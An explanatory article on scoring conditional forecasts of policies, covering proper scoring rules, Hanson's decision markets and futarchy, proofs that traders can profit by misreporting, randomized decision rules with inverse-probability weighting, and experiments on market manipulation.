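# Conditional Forecasts of Policies, and How to Score Them When Only One Policy Is Tried

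## What is a conditional forecast of a policy, and which part of it can be scored?

A conditional forecast of a policy is a probability, or some other estimate, of an outcome assuming somebody adopts the policy. Before a meeting, a central bank might want to compare forecasts of unemployment two years from now if it raises interest rates and if it leaves them unchanged. The bank can do only one of these things, so the unemployment figure two years later can be used to score only the forecast for the option it chose. Since the 1990s, economists and computer scientists have worked on how to get honest forecasts of this kind and how far anyone should trust the comparison between them.

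### One decision, two rows

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, work with a company that has to choose between solar and wind energy and asks an expert for advice. The company needs a small table, with a row for each option and a column for each outcome:

| | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

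Each row is a complete forecast of one branch, meaning an option together with whatever would follow from it. The probabilities in each row add up to one separately, so the expert can change her forecast for wind without changing the numbers for solar.

On these numbers the company invests in solar, and its eventual profit or loss counts for or against the 2/3. A single result is weak evidence about any probability, but an expert who makes many such forecasts builds up a record. The 2/5 for wind can't be scored, because there is no wind project to make or lose money. Suppose a rival expert had given solar the same 2/3 but wind only 1/10. The rival would have recommended the same investment and received the same score. The two experts differ by a factor of four about wind, which matters a good deal if solar costs more to build, but their records will never show who was closer. With ten options,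 nine forecasts would go unscored, because only the realized branch, the one that happens, produces a result to score.

### How to pay for an honest probability

For an ordinary question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, there is a way to pay a forecaster that rewards honesty, but the obvious payment fails. Suppose an employer pays her, in dollars, the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70%, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars. If she reports 100%, she expects to earn 0.70 dollars, so the scheme rewards exaggeration.

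A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, writing in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His quadratic rule pays twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. For a reported chance of rain r, this simplifies to:

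- if it rains: 1 − 2(1 − r)²
- if it stays dry: 1 − 2r²

Now let q be the chance of rain that the forecaster really believes in. She weights the first payment by q and the second by 1 − q, and after some cancelling her expected pay is

1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(r − q)².

Her report r appears only in the last term, a squared gap with a minus sign in front, so she does best by reporting r = q, which makes the gap zero. If her belief is 70%, her expected score is 0.58 when she reports it honestly and 0.50 when she reports either 90% or 50%, since both are equally far from her belief. Many forecasting tournaments use an equivalent rule written as a penalty, the Brier score (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, includes a proof that the expected penalty is lowest at the honest report,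 where it equals q(1 − q). This remaining penalty comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no report can remove it.

A scoring rule is proper if no report gives a higher expected payment than the honest one, whatever the forecaster believes. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. Chen and colleagues point out that a flat payment of $5 for any forecast is proper but useless, because the forecaster earns the same whether or not she is honest. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. These incentives assume that the forecaster cares about her average pay and has no other stake in the answer. A risk-averse forecaster may shade her report toward the middle to avoid a bad result, though in theory paying her in lottery tickets instead of money solves this problem.

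Strictly proper rules also reward research. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who honestly reports a probability q expects to be paid 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 0.50 at 50% and rises toward 1 as q approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose a week of work would move her from 50% to either 10% or 90%. Her expected pay would be 0.82 in both cases, so the week is worth 0.32 to her. Wang and Yu (2026) show in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* that under any proper rule, the expected pay for an honest report is a convex function of the forecaster's belief, so better information never lowers it on average.

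### From one forecaster to a market

A scoring rule scores each person's forecast separately, so twenty people can give twenty probabilities, with no agreed way to merge them. A prediction market produces a single number. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy the contract and expect to profit.

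Such a market needs people on both sides, and on an obscure question there may be one person who knows something and nobody willing to bet against her. The economist Robin Hanson designed a way round this. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes a market scoring rule, under which a sponsor posts an opening forecast and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced. She earns money for an improvement and loses money for making things worse. With the quadratic rule and an opening forecast of 50%, two trades might go like this:

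| | New forecast of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 70% | +0.32 | −0.48 |
| Second trader | 60% | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| Cost to the sponsor | | 0.18 | −0.22 |

A trader cannot change the forecast she replaces, so subtracting its score does not affect her incentives, and she does best on each trade by reporting what she believes. If the second trader believes 60%, she expects to gain 0.02. Of all the forecasts, only the first and last affect what the sponsor pays, which in this example can never exceed 0.50. With only one trader, the arrangement is an ordinary scoring rule. Strict properness guarantees honest reporting only from a trader who considers one trade at a time. Chen and colleagues note that a trader who plans to return may gain by first misleading the others and then being paid to correct the forecast.

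### Bets that lapse

A sponsor can get a forecast for each row of the solar and wind table by opening one market per row and voiding the bets in every market whose option the company does not take. A market in which all bets are cancelled and refunded unless a stated condition holds is called a conditional market. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, describes a contract priced at 12 cents. The buyer gets her 12 cents back if the condition fails. Otherwise, the contract pays $1 or nothing, depending on the outcome.

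The operator does not have to handle refunds. *Policy Markets*, a short note that Hanson posted in April 1996, uses the question of whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make a war more likely. One asset pays $1 if Clinton wins and the United States then goes to war, and another pays $1 if Clinton wins, whether or not there is a war. A trader who exchanges 0.12 units of the second asset for one unit of the first is betting that war will follow if Clinton wins, without taking any risk on the election itself. If Clinton wins and war follows, she gains 88 cents, and if he wins and there is no war, she loses 12 cents. If he loses, both assets are worthless and the trade has cost her nothing.

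What does voiding do to the incentive for honesty? Suppose a sponsor scores the forecast for one option by the quadratic rule if the company takes that option, and pays nothing if it does not. Let a be the chance that the company takes it, and let q now stand for the forecaster's probability of a profit given that it does. Her expected pay is

a × [1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(r − q)²].

If a is a fixed number above zero, the best report is still r = q. Voiding alone therefore leaves a strictly proper rule strictly proper, but it weakens the incentive to forecast accurately. When a is 5%, overstating a probability by twenty points worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.004 instead of 0.08, and the expected gain from the week of research falls from 0.32 to 0.016. If the company is certain to reject an option, a is zero and every report gets the same score. So forecasters are likely to be least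 careful about policies that nobody expects to be adopted, even when they have no motive to lie.

### Deciding by market

A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices somebody uses to choose among the options. Hanson moved from conditional markets to this method of decision at once, and he had named it by 1999. *My Best Idea* (2026), a blog post in which he looks back over thirty years, describes it as a combination of two familiar ideas, that speculative markets are good at gathering information and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a particular choice. *Decision Markets* (Hanson 1999), the slides of a talk at George Mason University, pairs choices with measurable outcomes, including school vouchers with test scores and the choice of a chief executive with the stock price.

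Futarchy is the same device at the scale of a state. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement, while speculators bet on welfare with and without a given proposal. The proposal would become law whenever market prices clearly implied higher expected welfare with it, so voters would control only the goals of policy and no longer the means. If the market does not favor the proposal, the operators close the market that was conditional on adopting it, because, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes, that condition can no longer occur. Forecasts like those in the unscored row of the table are therefore routine under futarchy. In 1999 Hanson blamed the lack of trials mostly on gambling law. In *My Best Idea* he blames the politics inside organizations, and notes that some trials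 have begun in the last few years.

The Clinton market and futarchy differ in whether the prices determine the decision. Voters could have read the Clinton market's prices, but they would have chosen for their own reasons. Under futarchy, the prices determine the choice through a decision rule, an announced way of turning forecasts into a choice. The simplest is the max rule, which always takes the option with the best forecast. Many real cases would fall between the two, such as a company board that looks at the prices and then makes up its own mind. A trader then has to guess how much weight the board will give the prices.

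The formula for a voided bet shows two difficulties. The first concerns a, the chance that the option goes ahead. The formula favors honesty only if a is fixed, but when forecasts influence the choice, a forecaster's report changes a. She may then earn more by steering the company toward a branch where she expects a good score than by telling it the truth. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which an expert expects a profit from lying and nothing from honesty. This can happen even if she has no outside interest in the decision. Bribes and business interests would be additional reasons to mislead the company, and Hanson treats them as a separate problem in his slides, *Conditional Markets*.

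The other difficulty is that q may not reflect the causal effect of the policy, the difference that the policy itself makes, which is what the company wanted to know. An honest forecaster reports the probability of the outcome given that the company takes the option. This can differ from the probability that taking the option would bring about, because the choice of a policy can itself be evidence about the world, and a good forecaster will take that evidence into account.

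Either difficulty can occur without the other. Someone betting on whether there will be war if Clinton wins has practically no influence on the election and so no reason to shade her forecast, yet the gap between the two war prices may partly reflect the circumstances in which Clinton wins. Hanson thinks that using market prices to make the decision largely solves this problem. His post *Decision Selection Bias* attributes the gap between conditional and causal estimates to decisions based on information not reflected in the prices, and recommends letting market prices determine the decision directly, at a clearly announced moment. Dynomight denies that this solves the problem. Even if Hanson is right, his recommendation has a drawback, because when prices determine the decision, every trader has some influence over which forecasts get scored.

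## Can a forecaster profit by misreporting when the forecast steers the choice?

Chen and colleagues show that a forecaster can profit by misreporting, with an example about the same energy company. This time the 2/3 for solar and the 2/5 for wind are the current prices in a decision market that pays by the quadratic rule. The company follows the max rule, so it will build whichever looks more likely to make a profit. One expert has yet to trade. She agrees with the price for wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance of making a profit. She doesn't care which the company builds.

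### An honest report that earns nothing

Suppose she reports both beliefs honestly. The prices are now 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, so the company builds wind and voids the solar market. She corrected only the solar price, and she earns nothing for that because the market is void. She also earns nothing in the wind market, because she left its price unchanged.

Now suppose she reports 1/3 for solar but declares that wind has no chance at all. The company builds solar and voids the wind market, along with her false claim. Her solar forecast counts. The squares of 1/3 and 2/3 add up to 5/9, so the quadratic rule gives these scores:

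| | Solar makes a profit | Solar makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Her forecast (1/3 chance of profit) | 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 | 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 |
| The forecast she replaced (2/3) | 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 | 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 |
| Her payment | −2/3 | +2/3 |

She believes that the chance of a profit is 1/3, so she expects to earn

1/3 × (−2/3) + 2/3 × (2/3) = 2/9.

The company gets a project with a 1/3 chance of success instead of one with a 2/5 chance, and the market's sponsor pays her for causing this.

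Under the quadratic rule, a trader who replaces a wrong price with her honest forecast expects to earn twice the square of the error, here 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9, the same number as before. So she wants the company to choose the option whose price is furthest from the truth. If that is also the best option, she has no reason to lie.

Any figure for wind below 1/3 would work, so she doesn't have to call it hopeless. She could also leave the wind price alone and set the solar price just above 2/5, which would earn her about 0.213, almost as much as the 0.222 from the first lie. Overstating the worse option is much harder for other traders to correct than understating the better one.

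### What a sponsor can get from a single expert

Othman and Sandholm, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, were the first to analyze this problem, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They begin with an expert who works alone and is paid her full score, without subtracting the score of an earlier forecast.

Their first result is that no score is strictly proper under a deterministic decision rule, which always turns the same forecasts into the same choice. If the expert changes her forecast for the rejected option without changing the choice, the chosen option, its forecast and its outcome all stay the same, so her pay does too. Strict propriety requires her honest report to be the only best one, but the altered report pays equally well. Such a change is always possible because the rule sorts infinitely many pairs of forecasts into only two choices. Leaving the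 choice partly to chance avoids the problem.

A company might not mind this much, since wrong numbers hardly matter for an option it was right to reject. Othman and Sandholm therefore set a weaker standard, which they call quasi-strict. The expert must do strictly worse if she makes the wrong option look best, or if she misstates the probability for the best one. She can report any probabilities for the other options, as long as they stay below the best option's.

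Under the max rule, the familiar scoring rules fail even this standard. Suppose an expert believes that one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and the company pays her by the logarithmic rule. If she is honest, the company takes the first option and her expected score is −0.301. If she reports 25% for the second option and less than that for the first, the company takes the second and her expected score rises to −0.244. (These figures use base-10 logarithms, as Othman and Sandholm do; natural logarithms give −0.69 and −0.56.) Under the quadratic rule, the same misreport raises her expected score from 0.50 to 0.625.

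Both rules are symmetric, meaning that they treat success and failure alike. On average, a well-founded forecast of 25% scores the same as a well-founded forecast of 75%, and a well-founded forecast of 50% scores lowest. An expert who wants a high score will therefore prefer a project that will probably fail to one with an even chance of success. Othman and Sandholm prove that every symmetric rule fails for this reason, and that the asymmetric rules they found in the literature also fail.

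It is possible to build an asymmetric rule that works. For a report r, pay the expert r − r²/2 if the chosen option succeeds and −r²/2 if it fails. If she believes that the chance of success is q, she expects

q²/2 − (r − q)²/2.

The first term rises with q, so it gives her a stake in the company's success. The second is the usual penalty for a dishonest report. In the example, she expects 0.125 if she reports honestly and at most 0.031 if she gets the company to take the 25% option. She now wants the company to make the right choice and to know the right probability for it, which is all that the quasi-strict standard requires.

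### Why the repair fails in a market

In a market, the score of the forecast she replaced comes off her pay. If p is the old price, her expected gain on the chosen option under the asymmetric rule is

(p − q)²/2 − (r − q)²/2.

The term that gave her a stake in success appears in both scores and cancels out, so she again looks for the largest error.

Othman and Sandholm give an example with prices of 0.80 and 0.20 for two options whose true chances of success are 0.80 and 0.75. A trader who knows the truth and reports it raises the second price to 0.75. The company takes the first option, whose price was right all along, and she earns nothing. If she raises the second price to just above 0.80 instead, the company takes the second option and she expects to gain

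(0.55² − 0.05²)/2 = 0.15.

In trading terms, she has bought 0.6 of a $1 contract at an average price of 50 cents per contract, when a full contract was worth 75 cents. She overpaid during the last few cents of the price rise, but that small loss made the rest of the trade count. The company's chance of success has fallen by five percentage points.

Changing the scoring rule again doesn't help. When the best option is already priced correctly, a trader can't earn anything on it. If another option is nearly as good but priced far too low, she can earn a lot by correcting its price, and she only has to exaggerate slightly to get it chosen. Under the rule used here, lying is profitable whenever the error in the second option's price is larger than the exaggeration needed. If the best option is priced at 0.80 and the second at 0.20, lying is profitable for any true value of the second option between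 0.50 and 0.80. Near the bottom of that range, the trader earns almost nothing and the company loses nearly thirty percentage points.

The next well-informed trader has no financial incentive to correct the misreport. She finds prices of 0.80 for the first option and slightly over 0.80 for the second, and she knows that the second should be 0.75. If she lowers it, the company goes back to the first option and voids her correction. The first price is already correct, so she earns no more than she would by doing nothing.

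Understating the better option is riskier for a trader who misreports. Suppose the first trader had put the second option at 0.75, its true value, and cut the first to 0.70. The next trader could restore the first to 0.80 and expect to earn 0.005, because her correction would make the company choose the first option and so would be scored. The first trader would lose the same amount.

Since correcting the exaggeration costs nothing either, an employee who wants the company to do well might still do it. But the liar can then raise the price again. This costs her about 0.001 in expectation and protects a gain of 0.15, so the outcome depends on who trades last. *Carroll Mechanisms*, a research agenda from January 2026, still accepts Othman and Sandholm's result and regards making real decisions with anything like a prediction market as a hard problem in general.

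### Markets without refunds

All these lies work only because bets on rejected options are refunded. The trader can misreport on an option that the company will reject without losing money, and she can get the bets on an option voided when the truth about it would be unprofitable for her. An obvious response is to stop voiding bets, and Othman and Sandholm considered two ways of doing so.

In the first, which they call joint elicitation, traders buy the same two kinds of contract as in Hanson's Clinton market, one on the choice together with the outcome and one on the choice alone. Dividing the first price by the second gives the probability of the outcome conditional on the choice. The problem is that traders can now bet on the decision while they are making it.

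Suppose a contract on the company building wind costs 90 cents, and one on its building wind and making a profit costs 63 cents. The same contracts for solar cost 10 cents and 6 cents. The conditional probability of profit is therefore 70% for wind and 60% for solar, so the company is about to build wind. Just before the market closes, a trader raises the price of solar to 99 cents and keeps its chance of profit at 60%. She splits the remaining cent for wind evenly between profit and loss, which lowers wind's chance of profit to 50%, so the company builds solar. Whether or not solar makes a profit, she has multiplied the probability of the actual outcome by 9.9, and the logarithmic rule (with natural logarithms) pays her 2.3. She can do this without knowing anything about energy. A last-minute bet on wind would have earned her about 0.1 at most, so she earns more by switching the company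 to the option it was unlikely to choose.

The other way is to let people bet only on the outcome. Suppose the only contract pays $1 if the company makes a profit. If traders expect the company to find the better option, they will price this contract at 70 cents whether wind has a 70% chance of making a profit and solar 60%, or the reverse. So the company can't tell from the price which to build. It could ask the traders for advice, but anyone who has bet against a profit would gain by recommending the worse option.

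Joint markets have nevertheless found new supporters. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey 2025), a post on the prediction market site Manifold, argues for them mainly on practical grounds. Someone who buys 100 conditional contracts at 50 cents and sells them at 75 has made €25, but she can't withdraw it until the decision, because the operator may have to reverse both trades. Bailey proposes four linked contracts, one for each pairing of a choice with a good or bad result, so that the operator never has to reverse a trade. A trader can still make a conditional bet by also buying both contracts on the other choice, which together return her money if that choice wins.

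A commenter under the post goes further and is confident that such markets resist manipulation better, because manipulators can't get their money back and their opponents can bet directly against a choice that ought not to happen. The commenter had just watched some very chaotic manipulators and is less sure that this would hold against strategic ones. Othman and Sandholm's analysis suggests that it would not if the company follows the max rule and traders know when the market closes. The hedge that Bailey describes lets a trader make the same 0.15 as before, and the new contracts also let her bet on a decision that she controls. If the company only consults the prices and then decides for itself, the objection is much weaker, while the practical advantages remain.

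Grainger, Sun and colleagues also make a formal case for joint markets in *A Simple Decision Market Model*. They prove that a joint market with a deterministic decision rule always chooses the best project. In their model, every trader has to trade and bids what she honestly thinks a contract is worth. Traders then work out what the others know from the first round of prices, and the second round reflects all of that information. The paper acknowledges that a last trader could exploit a joint market, but it assumes that no trader behaves strategically, and compares this to studying gravity without air resistance. The assumption is reasonable for studying how prices come to reflect traders' information, but because it excludes manipulation, the proof can't settle whether joint markets survive it.

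Their payment rule raises another doubt. When the market selects a project, the contract on that project and a good outcome pays out immediately, at the ratio of the two market prices. Traders therefore don't have to wait decades for the results of a mine or a health program, but their pay never depends on the actual results. Traders who together inflated a project's price would be paid at the inflated price.

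### Do people exploit the flaw?

A profitable misreport does harm only if a forecaster finds it. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) had simple learning programs search for one by trial and error. The programs' reports helped a decision-maker choose the better of two urns. Two thirds of the balls were red in a good urn and one third in a bad one. Each program was given the color of a single ball before reporting a probability for each urn. The decision-maker chose the urn with the higher final report, and the programs adjusted their reports in whatever direction had raised their scores.

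A program working alone usually learned to report honestly, although lying would have earned it more. Some programs learned to understate the other urn's prospects after drawing a red ball. As in the solar example, the ball had given them information about only one urn, so they could earn more if the decision-maker chose that one. None learned to do this after drawing a blue ball. Lying would have been profitable then too, but the lie had to be much bigger to change the choice, and any smaller lie just lost the program money. Programs that improve in small steps can't easily learn a lie like that. Their honesty is only mildly reassuring, because a trader who works out the payoffs in advance could go straight to the bigger lie.

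When three programs reported in turn, the first learned to overstate the chances of both urns. Its forecast for an urn was scored only if that urn was chosen after the others had reported, and a chosen urn is more likely than average to be good. The later programs corrected the exaggeration. The final reports were about as accurate as under a rule that chose partly at random, but the first program received far more than its share of the reward. Each program had drawn its own ball, so the later ones had new information to add, whereas Othman and Sandholm's later trader can add only the correction.

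Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, ran the test with people recruited on the online labor platform Mechanical Turk. There were again two urns, each with either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100, and a computerized decision-maker programmed to try to draw a black ball. The participants knew what was in each urn. They traded in two markets, one for each urn, for eight rounds, and earned about $2.50 on average. To encourage manipulation, the researchers turned away nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules and displayed each market's expected payout on the screen. When lying was profitable, it earned about five times as much as honesty on average.

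In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone against an automated market maker, under one of four rules. The decision-maker either drew from both urns, picked one by a coin toss, took the one with the higher price, or picked at random with better odds for the higher price. The first two rules give no reason to lie, so they serve as a baseline. The researchers then counted how often the worse urn had ended up with the higher price:

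| How the decision-maker chose | Worse urn had the higher price | Decision-maker chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | no choice to make |
| Coin toss | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| At random, favoring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |

Some people did exploit the flaw. In the rounds where lying was profitable, the combined error of the two prices was about 33 points under the first rule and almost 6 points larger under the last two. In the other rounds there was no significant difference. This did little damage to decisions, since following the prices led to the worse urn only three or four percentage points more often than in the baseline groups. Far more of the mistakes came from people who had no reason to lie and knew the right answer, but still left the prices in the wrong order.

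When Teschner and colleagues left part of the choice to chance, people did not become more honest, and the number of bad choices nearly doubled. But this is a poor test of the remedy theorists propose, which also raises the pay for forecasts about options that were unlikely to be chosen. Teschner and colleagues describe no such adjustment.

The second experiment put participants in pairs, with a clock, and compared only the coin toss with the higher-price rule. In rounds where lying was profitable, the combined error was 0.6 points smaller under the higher-price rule. The data are too imprecise to support the researchers' conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The estimate comes from 283 rounds and has a standard error of 5 points, so it is compatible with an effect as large as the one in the first experiment, or with none. Nor does the experiment establish that a second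 trader discourages manipulation, though she may well do so, since she can undo some lies.

It is also unclear how much protection the average participant's honesty provides. Teschner and colleagues observe that manipulation happens at the margin, and that a larger and more open market is more likely to attract somebody who understands both the subject and how to manipulate the market. They mention the case of the American Civics Exchange, which ran markets on political events and awarded cash prizes according to prices at a monthly freeze. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, and the exchange switched to a random, unannounced closing time. A decision market that closes at a known moment gives the last trader the same opportunity, although the exchange's markets were not conditional. A hidden closing time would make her lie riskier,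 but it would sacrifice some of the clarity that Hanson wanted when he recommended deciding at an announced moment.

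## Does choosing at random restore honest forecasts, and what does it cost?

The energy expert lied about wind because an honest report would have left her solar forecast unscored. Chen and colleagues show that a company can remove this motive if it gives every option some chance of being chosen, regardless of the forecasts, and scales up the payments for forecasts about an option when it chooses one that had only a small chance. A decision rule that gives every option some chance is said to have full support.

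They compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one of the ten questions on each exam. If students expect him to grade question 1, they will work on that and neglect the rest. Suppose instead that he draws the question at random, with a 55% chance for question 1 and 5% for each of the others, and divides the mark by the probability of drawing that question. A mark on question 7 is then multiplied by 20, and a mark on question 1 by about 1.8. On average, students get the same total as if he had graded everything, so they no longer gain by neglecting a question.

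### Why the company can't rule anything out

A decision rule might prevent the company from ever building wind if the final prices reach certain values. Suppose two experts agree about solar but disagree about wind. At those prices, wind can't affect what either expert earns, so any given report is worth the same to both, and a report that is best for one is also best for the other. But their honest reports differ, so honesty can't be the single best report for both. This is true for any scoring formula, because the argument doesn't depend on which one is used.

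Othman and Sandholm had proved this for rules that never choose at random. In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result to every rule that sometimes excludes an option, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A small exception applies to a company that consults a single expert rather than a market. It may exclude an option after certain exact forecasts, as long as some forecasts arbitrarily close to those give every option a chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception is useful in practice.

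### Dividing the score by the chance

Full support is also sufficient. Let a be the chance that the company takes a particular option once the market has closed, and let s be the score that a trader expects for her forecast of that option under an ordinary strictly proper rule. If the company takes the option, it pays her the score divided by a. Her expected pay from that option is

a × (s/a) = s.

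The chance cancels out, so in total she expects to earn what she would earn if the company could try every option and score every forecast. She can still influence a, but she gains nothing by it, and each s is highest when she is honest. This division is called inverse-probability weighting. In a market, the company also divides the score of the forecast she replaced, so the result is the same.

The cancellation works for any chance above zero, so the company can favor the best option as heavily as it likes. It can even set the odds after seeing the final prices, provided that traders trust it to leave every option some chance. Chen and colleagues prove that every strictly proper arrangement for a market uses some form of this method, dividing the part of the pay that depends on the outcome by the chance that the option is chosen.

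Now return to the expert who thinks solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit when the price is 2/3, and who agrees with the price of 2/5 for wind. Suppose the company gives the option with the higher price a 90% chance and the other 10%. If she is honest, solar has the lower price, and she faces these possibilities:

| | Chance, by her own beliefs | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds wind | 90% | 0 |
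| Company builds solar and makes a loss | 6.7% | +6.67 |
| Company builds solar and makes a profit | 3.3% | −6.67 |

Her expected pay is 2/9, the same as the lie used to earn her. If she declares wind hopeless, the company will probably build solar, but her solar forecast still earns her only 2/9 on average, because the payments on it shrink to plus or minus 0.74. Her false claim about wind now counts too, and replacing a correct 2/5 with zero costs her 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on average, so she expects to lose about 0.10.

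Othman and Sandholm did not think a small random chance would help by itself, and without the division it doesn't. Suppose the company keeps the 90% and 10% chances but doesn't divide the scores. If the expert is honest, her expected score is a tenth of 2/9, or 0.022. If she prices wind slightly below 1/3, the company builds solar 90% of the time and her expected score is about 0.20. The false wind price counts only in the remaining 10% of cases and lowers her expected score by less than 0.001. Lying gives her a higher expected score until the company gives the lower-priced option about a 49% chance. With the division, honesty is best even if that chance is 1%.

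Traders who plan ahead are harder to analyze, as in an ordinary market. If what each trader knows about solar is irrelevant to wind, results about ordinary prediction markets still apply, and the prices eventually reflect everything the traders know. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this also happens when the same knowledge is relevant to both, as a forecast of electricity prices would be.

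### What honesty costs the company

The most obvious drawback of choosing at random is that the company sometimes has to take an option it believes to be worse. In the solar case, building solar 10% of the time lowers the average chance of a profit by only 0.67 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the successful lie. The loss is this small only because the two options have similar chances of a profit. Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, gives the example of a doctor who asks specialists about two treatments. To keep their forecasts honest, she would have to give some patients the treatment the specialists consider worse, which Wang says appears to be unethical.

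The company could choose solar at random very rarely, but then the payments grow. If it builds solar only 1% of the time, the expert gains or loses $66.67 when it does and gets nothing otherwise. She must be able to lose $66.67 for an expected gain of 22 cents, and many people who know something about solar energy would decline.

The sponsor has the same problem. On average, it pays what it would pay for a separate prediction market on every option, whatever odds it uses to choose among them. But its maximum cost grows without bound as an option's chance of being chosen approaches zero. For a quadratic market that opens at 50%, the maximum rises from 0.50 to 5 for an option with a 10% chance and to 50 for one with a 1% chance.

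Chen and colleagues work out how a sponsor with a fixed budget should set the probabilities. When trading ends, the sponsor divides the largest undivided payment it could owe on each option by its budget. The result is the smallest probability it can give that option, and any probability left over goes to the best one. Suppose the two markets opened at 50% and closed at 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The most the company could owe on solar is 7/9 − 1/2 = 0.28, so with a budget of $5 it must build solar at least 5.6% of the time, and with $50 at least 0.56%. Oddly, starting from even odds, a sponsor with a fixed budget must try an option more often the more certain traders are that it will fail. If traders had pushed solar's price to zero, the company could have owed 0.50, and the $5 budget would have forced it to build solar at least 10% of the time.

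Finally, traders have to believe the promise to follow the draw. In the 2011 paper, a project manager uses a market to choose between two developers, and must be willing to hire the one who looks slower. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and think decision markets will probably need a more credible design before anyone uses them in practice. A company can prove its draw was fair, for instance by using a public lottery number, but it is harder to prove that it will build solar when the prices favor wind and shareholders can see them.

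Even slight doubt that the company will build the option it draws can give the expert a reason to lie. Suppose she thinks there is a 4% chance that the company, having drawn the lower-priced option, will back out and build the other one. Under the 90% and 10% rule, she then does slightly better by putting wind just below 1/3 than by being honest. The gain is only about a tenth of a cent, but it grows with the doubt. At a 50% chance of backing out, she earns about 0.23 by lying and 0.11 by being honest.

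### Moving the risk from traders to the sponsor

Traders on prediction markets are used to buying shares, and few would want to owe $66.67 afterwards. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a version in which traders can't end up owing money. A trader buys shares in, for example, solar making a profit. If the company builds solar and makes a profit, each share pays $1 divided by the chance solar had of being chosen, which is $10 at a 10% chance. Otherwise the share pays nothing, and the trader gets no refund. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders expect to earn the same as under divided scores.

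A trader can lose only what she paid for her shares, but somebody has to bear the risk that she no longer takes. In one of their examples, the market uses the logarithmic rule and both options open at 50%. A trader spends $2.05 to move the first option to 88% and the second to 27%. If the first option has a small chance, the greatest possible losses in dollars come to:

| | Trader | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
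| Divided scores, 10% chance | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| Shares, 10% chance | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| Divided scores, 1% chance | 143.4 | 56.6 |
| Shares, 1% chance | 2.1 | 197.9 |

The sponsor also can't know its greatest possible loss in advance, because a trader can bet as much as she likes on whether the company will build solar. For $1,000, she can buy 1,000 shares in solar making a profit and 1,000 in solar making a loss, which leaves the price unchanged. If solar has a 10% chance of being chosen, these shares together pay $10,000 if the company builds it and nothing otherwise. She can't profit by steering the company toward solar, as she could in a joint market, because the payout falls as solar becomes more likely.

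Wang and Pfeiffer propose that an outside insurer sell the sponsor matching tickets, so that the insurer owes the sponsor money when the sponsor owes the traders. The sponsor then knows, before the market opens, the most it can lose. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, had assumed an insurer who doesn't mind risk. Wang and Pfeiffer later concede that a real insurer would probably want a fee, but think a small one might be worth paying. That seems right for a company with a few thousand dollars at stake. Someone still has to have the money ready, though, and the amount needed grows as the bad choice becomes rarer.

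### Voiding nearly every market

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post, takes rare randomizing much further. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it reveals about the world. The post is mainly about confounding, but its scheme also bears on honesty.) The operator voids all the bets with a probability of 99.9%, and the decision-maker then looks at the prices and does whatever seems best. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the bets stand and the decision-maker picks an option at random, without regard to the prices. No trader can influence the chance that her forecast will count, so the voiding gives her no reason to misstate it.

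To keep traders interested, the sponsor has to multiply its subsidy by 1,000. A subsidy of $10,000 becomes $10 million, which the sponsor pays one time in a thousand. The post suggests that insurance against this would cost about $10,010. The risk is easy to insure because it depends only on a public draw, but a $10 margin is too small. A comment under the post gives the example of an insurer with a million clients. At $10 million a payout, that insurer would expect about 1,000 payouts and a $10 million profit, but chance would typically move its total payouts by about $316 million in either direction. A margin of $1,000 per client would be comfortable, so the insurance could work at a price nearer $11,000 once there were enough clients. With few clients to spread the risk, the insurer would have to charge the first sponsor much more.

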